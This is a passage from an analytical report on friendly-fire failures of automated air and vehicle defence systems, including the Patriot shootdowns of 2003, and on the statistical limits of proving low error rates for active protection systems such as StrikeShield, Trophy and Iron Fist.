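Identification friend or foe (IFF) also failed. The Tornado's IFF equipment passed a ground check but probably lost power later without a cockpit warning. The battery could query aircraft with an encrypted code but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

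Patriot batteries were also isolated. The one that hit the Tornado was still awaiting communications equipment from the United States, and reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. In the F/A-18 case, CNA reports that a radar aircraft had already marked the jet as friendly. Patriot was tracking the same jet as "unknown" and did not connect the two tracks.

Finally, crews trusted the software too much. Hawley reports that earlier tests had revealed classification errors, but the operators' training never covered them. Patriot's culture emphasised reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of fixed drills, and inexperienced people often held key positions.

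*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes classification, IFF and the operator as three independent safeguards that all failed to protect the Tornado. The British findings suggest that they were closely linked. The software classified the jet as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, and the crew then relied on that classification. The missing communications equipment deprived the crew of a wider view and may also have made the simpler IFF codes harder to obtain.

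The risk is much higher when one safeguard's failure makes the others more likely to fail. If three safeguards each fail independently in one of 100 cases, all three fail together once in a million cases. If the failure of one makes each of the others fail half the time, all three fail together once in 400 cases. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) criticises risk calculations for treating such events as independent.

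The Army has since changed Patriot's software and training, but sources disagree about how well the changes worked. CNAS states that the Army has corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley, who observed a test of updated software, found that similar errors were still far too frequent. In 2017, he wrote that they still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. His account is more convincing because he has direct experience of the tests.

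### Seven ways to fail

The Patriot cases involved several of the failures in the table, often in combination.

| Error mode | What triggers it | How it shows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False engagement | A harmless object fits the firing rule, or the system tracks something that is not there | A shot at a friend, a civilian or nothing | Narrow rules, different kinds of sensor, protected routes for friendly aircraft |
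| Miss | A threat falls outside the rule, is hidden or looks unfamiliar | Often nothing until impact | Overlapping sensors, wider rules |
| Wrong track | Objects cross, or two systems fail to match their tracks | A verdict or permission applies to the wrong object | Shared tracks, a new identity check after objects cross |
| Late answer | Crowded scenes, overheated chips or slow communications | A correct answer about an old situation | Spare computing capacity, an expiry time for each answer |
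| Same error in every copy | Shared software, settings or missing data | Many units make the same mistake at once | Different designs, gradual updates, limits on shots |
| Automated systems reacting to one another | One system's response fits another system's rule for a threat | Rapid escalation with no new outside cause | Shared data, delays, automatic halts |
| Operators approving whatever is shown | Long periods without errors, little time, no other information | Fast approval of almost every recommendation | Practice with false alarms, independent information |

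Some remedies for one error make another more likely. For example, discarding an expired answer stops the system from firing at an old position, but may let the threat through.

The system may also be unable to detect its mistake. CNAS notes that Patriot could not detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft. If nobody had told the crew, the software could have treated the next aircraft the same way.

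### The same error in every copy

Copies of a program usually reach the same conclusion from the same data, whereas people in the same situation often disagree. An error that only one crew might have made can therefore occur across a whole automated fleet at the same time.

If a force has 100 automatic batteries, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false engagement per day, it will average one false engagement a day. If the errors are independent, five or more will occur on only about one day in 300. If the same cause triggers them all, all 100 batteries will fire wrongly on one day in 100, on average, and none will on the other 99. The daily average is the same, but a commander could use the system for three months without seeing any sign of danger.

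A second copy of the same software is therefore a poor check on the first. If two batteries running the same software track the Tornado from similar directions, both may classify it as a missile. A vote between them would make the answer look more certain without making it more accurate. A separately developed program or a different kind of sensor would be a better check, although it could still make the same mistake if it relied on the same IFF reply.

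CNAS argues that human crews limited the damage from Patriot in 2003. The rare circumstances behind the F/A-18 shootdown were unlikely to recur, but the combination that led to the Tornado's loss could have recurred. The errors did not spread because crews could stop firing once they realised something was wrong. A fully automatic system with nobody watching could have kept firing until it ran out of missiles.

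Automatic limits could prevent some wrong shots. For example, a battery could stop after firing once at an aircraft until a person had reviewed the shot. But if 100 batteries made the same error, they could still fire 100 wrong shots, and a battery waiting for review couldn't respond to a second real attacker. Installing new software on a few batteries first would reduce the number exposed to a new fault, but wouldn't help with a fault that every battery already has.

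### Automated systems reacting to one another

Two systems can each follow their rules correctly and still produce a result nobody wanted. For example, one side's radar locks onto an aircraft, the aircraft's defences treat the lock as an attack, and their response gives the radar's owner a reason to fire. Somebody may recognise the mistake if people have to approve each step, but a fully automatic exchange may be over before anyone understands how it began.

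In a similar incident in Iraq, within days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar. Nobody died. The Defense Science Board reports that the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. The incident shows how a false threat can provoke a real response, but a person decided to fire, so it is not evidence of how two automatic weapons would behave.

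The evidence for automatic escalation comes mainly from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. As CNAS recounts, US regulators initially traced the crash to a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sales and to one another. Others dispute this explanation, and US prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market, but the trading programs at least made the fall worse.

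Stock exchanges have since added automatic trading halts that take effect when prices fall too quickly. On one day in August 2015, there were more than 1,000 of them. Opposing armies have no common authority to impose a pause, so each side would have to build limits into its own weapons, and would worry that the enemy might exploit them. Allies, however, can share tracking data and agree in advance how their systems should respond to one another.

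### Operators who approve whatever is shown

Requiring a person to approve each shot is a safeguard only if that person sometimes refuses. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily, grows when the system is usually right, when time is short, and when the operator has no other source of information.

The system described earlier raises 41 false alarms and 9 real ones. An operator with good independent information might reject 90 per cent of the false alarms and 5 per cent of the real ones. About four false engagements would remain, and the system would still engage almost every missile. An operator who approves 98 per cent of all alarms would allow about 40 false engagements. Both operators would satisfy a rule that requires a person to authorise every shot.

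Long, uneventful shifts make it harder to stay alert. A US general described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably. He argues that if the crew is poorly trained, such a system is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is in.

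Even trained operators may need a long time to work out what has gone wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took eight minutes to find a closed cooling valve and more than two hours to find another that had stuck open. CNAS uses the accident to show how hard it is to correct a complex system when its instruments are misleading. An operator with ten seconds to judge a missile track has far less time to find a fault.

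Better training helps if it includes the system's mistakes. Hawley quotes a Defense Science Board recommendation that Patriot crews train on confusing situations that include surprises. Since 2003, instructors have taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training may not be enough if the display encourages crews to agree with the system. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

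Operators can also trust a system too little. After dozens of false alarms, a crew may dismiss a real one. The right amount of trust depends on how common real threats are, which can change overnight when an attack begins.

A person can catch a warning system's false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he judged that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He considered the low base rate of such attacks, a factor missing from the warning system. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

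### People make mistakes too

Defenders of automatic fire can reply, with evidence, that Petrov is an exception and that people often shoot at the wrong target even when no software is involved. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent.

That figure is not comparable with Patriot's 18 per cent, though the two are close, because one is a share of casualties and the other a share of engagements. Neither comes from a fair comparison, which would require testing people and software on the same targets, with the same information and time, and counting the false engagements and misses of each.

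More time does not always prevent human error. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, a drone crew watched a convoy for about three and a half hours. Image analysts told the crew that children were present, but the information did not reach the ground forces deciding whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. An automatic system might have passed on the analysts' message more reliably, but it could also have misidentified the people in the vehicles.

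On 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and attributed it to miscommunication and oversights, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

These findings show that a modern ship's crew can still fire at its own side's aircraft, more than two decades after the Patriot shootdowns. They do not show that automatic fire would have been safer, because if failed equipment gives a crew a false picture, software that depends on the same equipment may receive it too. They also do not show that automation caused the mistake, since poor training and communication can mislead a crew that does everything by hand.

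The loss of three American F-15E fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026 is even weaker evidence for either side. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* presents it as a warning about AI, but nobody appears to have shown publicly that automation played a part. A retired service member who had served in Kuwait told the magazine he was puzzled about how it could have happened. Three losses in one incident might suggest that one system repeated an error, but people sharing one mistaken belief could also explain them.

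Operators make mistakes, which is a good reason to doubt that their last-second approval makes a weapon safe. But removing them would not necessarily make it safer, because they also catch some of the software's errors. Whether removing them reduces total harm depends on how many errors they make, how many they catch, and how harmful false engagements are compared with misses.

CNA describes another way to reduce human error, which is to make more decisions at the planning stage, as international forces in Afghanistan began doing in 2009. They studied normal civilian life in an area and placed troops where they would be less likely to need heavy weapons. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. This supports making as many decisions as possible before an engagement, which is also how active protection systems work. But the planners in Afghanistan first learned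 who else was in the area, whereas Patriot's rule for anti-radiation missiles had not been adapted even to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

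## What tests can show about rare errors

Anyone who sets a firing rule in advance needs to know how often the system will fire wrongly. In 2003, Patriot wrongly engaged about one in 20,000 friendly flights, and an error that rare may never occur in a test of ordinary length. A test without failures puts an upper limit on the error rate, but that limit is usually much higher than people would expect from a clean record.

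### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 900 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.33 per cent, or one failure in 300. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials cannot show that. A single failure among the 900 would raise the bound to about 0.53 per cent.

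The rule also works for time. After T hours without a failure, the bound is 3 / T failures per hour, so up to three failures in the next T hours remain plausible. Showing by operation alone that a system fails less than once in ten million hours takes 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years for one unit running continuously. A thousand such units could do it in 3.4 years if they all ran the same version throughout. Butler and Finelli concluded in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates because the testing would take far too long.

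The arithmetic also assumes independent trials, but shots on a firing range often resemble one another. A crew may fire the same type of rocket at the same vehicle all afternoon in the same weather. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this using X, the chance that a run fails, and Λ, the chance that a run fails if the one before it did. When failures are rare but cluster, the upper bound on X becomes roughly 3 / (n(1 − Λ)), where n is the number of trials without a failure. If Λ is 0.9, 900 such trials give a bound of 3.3 per cent, the same as 90 independent trials would.

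### StrikeShield's 900 trials

In its brochure, Rheinmetall credits StrikeShield with "over 900 successful missile destruction trials" but does not give the number of failures. A system that succeeded in 900 of 1,200 trials would fit that description as well as one that never failed, although it would let one missile in four through. The 0.33 per cent bound applies only if there were no failures, and Rheinmetall does not appear to have claimed that publicly.

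Other test counts leave the number of failures unclear. A sponsored post on Breaking Defense (2021) mentions "more than 900 live fire tests" without calling them all successes. Janes' *StrikeShield APS serial production for Hungarian Lynx IFVs to begin in 2022* gives more than 1,149 live tests between 2009 and 2019. The difference of about 249 cannot be taken as a count of failures, because the two figures may cover different periods and kinds of test.

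Many of the trials also tested earlier products. According to the sponsored post, the 900 tests came before the third generation of the Active Defense System developed into StrikeShield. The sensors are changing again as Indra's radar is added. The two companies say they have already held several live-fire exercises with the radar, but the El Español article reporting this, *Indra integrará su radar AESA Nemus en el sistema de protección activa* (2026), gives no results. Trials with the older sensors are still good evidence that the blast can destroy a rocket, but weaker evidence that the new combination of sensors will detect one in time.

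Rheinmetall's 2018 press release *ADS GmbH defines the next generation of Active Protection System (APS)* makes a stronger claim. It puts the success rate at at least 999 in 1,000 responses, and possibly as high as 9,999 in 10,000, against all known missile threats in all expected natural conditions. Showing the lower rate by firing alone would take about 3,000 shots without a miss, and the higher rate about 30,000.

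### What the safety rating covers

Those success rates probably come from the safety standard rather than from a count of shots. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that people depend on for safety, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and sets two ranges of failure rates for each. For a function that acts only occasionally, SIL 3 allows between one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands and one in 1,000, the same limits as in the press release. For a function that works continuously, SIL 3 allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and the brochure gives the upper limit.

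In 2018, Rheinmetall was still planning to get the SIL 3 certificate. Breaking Defense's *Rheinmetall Rolls Out 'Safer' Active Protection For Tanks* (2018) names the assessor as TMS, a German firm that tests weapon safety for the country's armed forces. The brochure, dated March 2024, lists the rating as achieved and independently assured. This counts in Rheinmetall's favour, because few makers of such systems publish any outside assessment.

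Nobody can have measured the hourly rate by running the system. One unit running throughout the seven years of design, development and testing mentioned in the press release would accumulate about 61,000 hours, far short of 30 million. Engineers normally calculate such a figure by combining the known failure rates of components, while the standard's rules for design and checking are meant to keep faults out of the software. This is a legitimate method, but it mainly estimates how often something breaks.

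A system can also fire at a harmless object when every component works as designed, for example when the radar correctly measures a fast-moving piece of debris that is within the firing limits. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers of this kind, such as a working camera that misreads a scene.

StrikeShield's rating covers such mistakes only if the assessors included them among the dangers they examined, and Rheinmetall does not appear to have published a list of those dangers. Its lead engineer, Ronald Meixner, said in the press release that functional safety is about whether the system is safe for operators and bystanders, not whether it performs well. A wrong shot endangers bystanders, so the assessors may well have considered it. But the published rating is no evidence that the system mistakes a harmless object for a threat less than once in ten million hours.

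### Hits on known threats and hours without a shot

An interception test counts how many known threats the system stops. The demonstration described earlier, with one grenade fired from 18 m, was such a test. One success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, so makers need many shots. Even thousands would reveal little about false alarms. Almost everything that flies at the vehicle in the test is a real threat, so a system that fired at every moving object would get a perfect score.

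In a test of restraint, by contrast, the system observes harmless objects for a long time, and the testers count the hours and how many times it would have fired. A system that never fired would get a perfect score. The two results are therefore useful together only if they come from the same version with the same settings. Otherwise, a maker could tune one version to catch everything and another to ignore everything, and both would look excellent.

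Rheinmetall is unusual in having described tests of whether its system avoids reacting when there is no threat. According to Breaking Defense, the company drove the disarmed system through a car wash and blew dead leaves at its sensors. It also mounted the radar on the outside of a building for three years, and the radar never identified a bird or anything else as an incoming missile. These tests check for the right kind of error, false alarms, but the account comes from the company and includes no log or outside check.

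Three years is about 26,000 hours. By the rule of three, the result supports a rate below one false alarm per year of continuous operation, a limit more than a thousand times higher than 10⁻⁷ an hour. Hungary has ordered StrikeShield for 209 vehicles, according to Janes. If each system ran for four hours a day, the fleet would accumulate about 305,000 hours a year, and the three-year test result would be consistent with up to 35 false alarms a year across the fleet.

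The real number of wrong shots could be much lower, because a false radar alarm still has to pass the optical sensors before anything fires. It could also be higher, because the radar on the wall covered the same scene every day, while a vehicle on operations moves past other vehicles, gunfire and flying debris.

### What government testers found

The most detailed public record of active protection tests comes from the United States. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees weapons testing independently of the programmes that buy the weapons, has published summaries of the Army's trials, which are less favourable than the makers' accounts.

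The Army tested Trophy in 46 events in 2017. If its maker, Rafael, did not expect an intercept to succeed, the programme manager changed or dropped the event. In many cases, Rafael could also adjust tests and install software fixes beforehand. DOT&E reported that Trophy could stop two of the three classes of threat tested, but considered the results optimistic. These results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate by the rule of three, which requires trials that were not selected for success.

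Later tests of Trophy were harder. By September 2019, the Army and Marine Corps had run 62 live-fire tests, some with rain, concrete walls or background clutter, according to DOT&E. Another 39 followed in fiscal 2022 with a newer version of the tank. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* concludes that Trophy intercepts "most" incoming threats in basic range conditions, which suggests that it missed some. Even if it had missed none in those 39 tests, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 7 per cent.

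A later summary, DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)*, calls Trophy effective "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles". Two classified reports contain the details. DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank*, which covers fiscal 2021, says the Army had not written down what Trophy had to achieve. The testers therefore had no agreed standard to judge it against.

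Two other systems did worse. The American Iron Curtain, which also stops missiles right beside the vehicle, did not intercept enough threats, and DOT&E reported regular damage to the vehicle's armour even when an interception succeeded. It also had problems in low light and simulated rain. Iron Fist intercepted threats inconsistently in 2018, largely because some of its interceptors were duds and its launcher lost power, faults unrelated to how fast a computer recognises a rocket.

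Iron Fist stopped 50 per cent of threats in tests in 2018 and, after a redesign, 70 per cent in more difficult tests in 2022, according to an Army officer quoted in Defense News' *With issues resolved, Bradley to get Iron Fist protection system* (2023). He did not say how many shots the percentages covered. If the 2022 tests included 50 shots, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 82 per cent.

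The US Army tested StrikeShield's predecessor on the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle, from December 2018 to April 2019. In the first round, the makers set up test rigs in front of the vehicles or hung equipment on them instead of fully installing their systems, according to Defense News' *US Army needs another year to pick protection system for Stryker* (2019). DOT&E found that neither Rheinmetall's system nor a lighter version of Trophy was immediately suitable, and the Army chose neither.

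This rejection is little evidence of how well StrikeShield intercepts rockets. In The War Zone's *Army Hits Setbacks In Search For Active Protection System*, the Army's Stryker project manager says that both systems had "maturity challenges" but showed potential, and that the Stryker's limited space, weight and power make any system hard to fit.

According to Shephard Media's *US Army to test StrikeShield APS*, the Army later paid for more extensive firing trials of StrikeShield under an $11 million contract, due to start in October 2020. In January 2023, the Army was preparing another limited series of trials, to finish by the end of that fiscal year. No results from either series appear to be public, and the contents list of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) includes no Army article on active protection.

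The American summaries give the number of shots but not the hours without one, and they give no false-alarm rate. They also report that seven of the 2017 Trophy tests measured the risk to soldiers from fragments, and that in 2022 experienced sergeants asked for a way to put parts of Iron Fist's coverage on standby while soldiers get in and out of the vehicle. Standby would prevent some harm from wrong shots, but the request doesn't show how often they would happen.

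### Evidence beyond the firing range

Simulation can produce far more test hours than any fleet. A thousand computers running at ten times real speed would get through 30 million simulated hours in about four months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that simulation can make it feasible to test a complete system sufficiently, provided engineers have high confidence in its realism. DOT&E considers simulation necessary because live tests cannot cover every combat situation, but wants engineers to keep comparing the simulation's predictions with physical tests.

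A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. If most real false alarms come from objects that nobody modelled, 30 million simulated hours without a false alarm would not set an upper bound on the real rate. A simulation of Iron Fist's sensors and software would also have missed its dud interceptors and power failures.

Replaying recorded sensor data tests the software against real birds, weather and noise. Engineers can run old and new software on the same recording and examine every case where their outputs differ. However, a recording from one radar may be of little use for testing another. If developers keep adjusting the software until it passes, the recording becomes part of the training material, and passing is no longer an independent test. A replay on a fast office computer also would not reveal delays caused by heat or busy memory.

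A test closer to real use is to run the complete system on vehicles with its countermeasures disconnected and record when it would have fired. At four hours a day, the 209 Hungarian vehicles would need about 98 years to reach 30 million hours, but only a year to support a rate below one false alarm in 100,000 hours. A force could calculate how many wrong shots that rate implies and decide whether it is acceptable.

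The main weakness of testing on peacetime roads is that they have few of the things that confuse a system in battle, such as gunfire, explosions and debris. They also have no real rockets, so hours of driving there can't show how often the system would miss one. The count of false alarms is reliable only if the system records enough data for people to check each time it would have fired.

Staged fielding means arming a few vehicles first and adding more if nothing goes wrong. It limits the harm from a fault that shows up early, but a small group cannot reveal a rare one. Ten vehicles running four hours a day for three months accumulate about 3,600 hours. If none fires wrongly, a rate of one wrong shot per 1,200 hours is still plausible. At that rate, 209 vehicles running the same hours would fire wrongly about once every day and a half. The early vehicles may also have the best-trained crews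 and the manufacturer's engineers nearby.

Assessors can need less testing if they combine the results with what they already know. *Safety Case Templates* describes conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the assessors' prior confidence in the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that a system makes one dangerous error in ten million hours, and think that otherwise it makes one in 100,000. After 300,000 hours of testing without an error, they can be over 99 per cent sure of the lower rate. The rule of three would require a hundred times as much testing to support that rate.

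The testing time saved depends heavily on the worse error rate being considered. If that rate were one error in five million hours, the same 300,000 hours would leave the assessors' confidence at about 90 per cent, because both rates would very likely produce no errors in that time. The method is "conservative" because it assumes the least favourable starting beliefs that fit what the assessors are willing to claim, but it cannot correct a claim that was wrong to begin with.

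### Why retraining weakens old evidence

All of this evidence applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Engineers can often trace which parts of an ordinary program depend on an edit, but retraining a vision network can change millions of numbers at once, so it may respond differently to any image, including ones it handled correctly before. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, a thermal drone detector lost almost all its ability to find large drones while it learned to find small ones.

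*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, treats thorough retraining of a learning component, or a move to another country, as something that may change the failure rate. The old record is still some evidence because the two versions are related, but assessors have to state how closely the new failure rate follows the old one, rather than simply adding the hours together.

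Frequent updates leave little time to collect evidence about each version. If a fleet of 209 vehicles runs for four hours a day and receives a new network every week, each version accumulates only about 5,900 hours of operation. Even if a version causes no false alarms in its week, a true rate of three a week across the fleet remains plausible. This is a drawback of the rapid retraining that Vizgard and others promote, though an outdated network that no longer recognises the enemy's drones may be worse.

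Smaller changes can also spoil a test. During the 2022 trials of Iron Fist, the contractor changed the software and calibration so often that DOT&E could not assess the version that soldiers would receive. It recommended repeating the effectiveness and survivability tests once the software was final.

Developers can limit the problem by putting a separate, fixed check between the network and the weapon. The self-driving study gives a similar reason for sometimes assuming a constant failure rate: safety equipment that does not learn can keep the whole vehicle's failure rate low while the learning parts change. In an active protection system, the limits on speed and direction could serve as this check. If a retrained network could only block shots that those limits allow, the old tests of whether the system holds fire when it should would remain largely valid. The tests of interception would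 need repeating, because the new network might block a shot at a real rocket.

### Judging a claim of speed

A buyer needs six figures or facts before a claimed reaction time means much. The table applies them to StrikeShield's advertised 0.56 ms.

| What a buyer needs | Why | What is public for StrikeShield |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end points of the timing | Leaving out tracking can make the time many times shorter | "Between detection and engagement", with neither moment defined |
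| Slowest cases | One late answer can let a rocket through | One figure, with no percentile or number of runs |
| Conditions | Speed, weather, clutter and software version can all change the result | None given with the figure |
| False alarms per hour | A system can be fast because it needs little evidence | None in three years for one radar on a building |
| Misses | A fast response is useless if it fails | Over 900 successes, with no count of failures |
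| Who measured it | Makers choose which results to publish | No independent timing; the outside assessment concerns safety |

The largest gap in the evidence is on false alarms, and competitors with longer service have not filled it either. Trophy has more than two million operating hours, in combat and training, according to Rafael figures in hirado.hu's *Új védelmi rendszert kapnak a Leopard tankok* (2026), but the article does not give the number of wrong shots. If there were none, the rule of three would support a rate below one wrong shot in about 670,000 hours, which would be the strongest evidence for any such system that it rarely fires in error.

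Makers have a good reason to withhold some of these figures. An enemy could use a list of misses by range and weather to choose when to attack, which may be why DOT&E keeps Trophy's exceptions classified. An enemy would learn much less from the start and end points of a timing, or from a count of hours without a false alarm. Buyers can ask for the sensitive figures in confidence, preferably from tests that the maker did not run.
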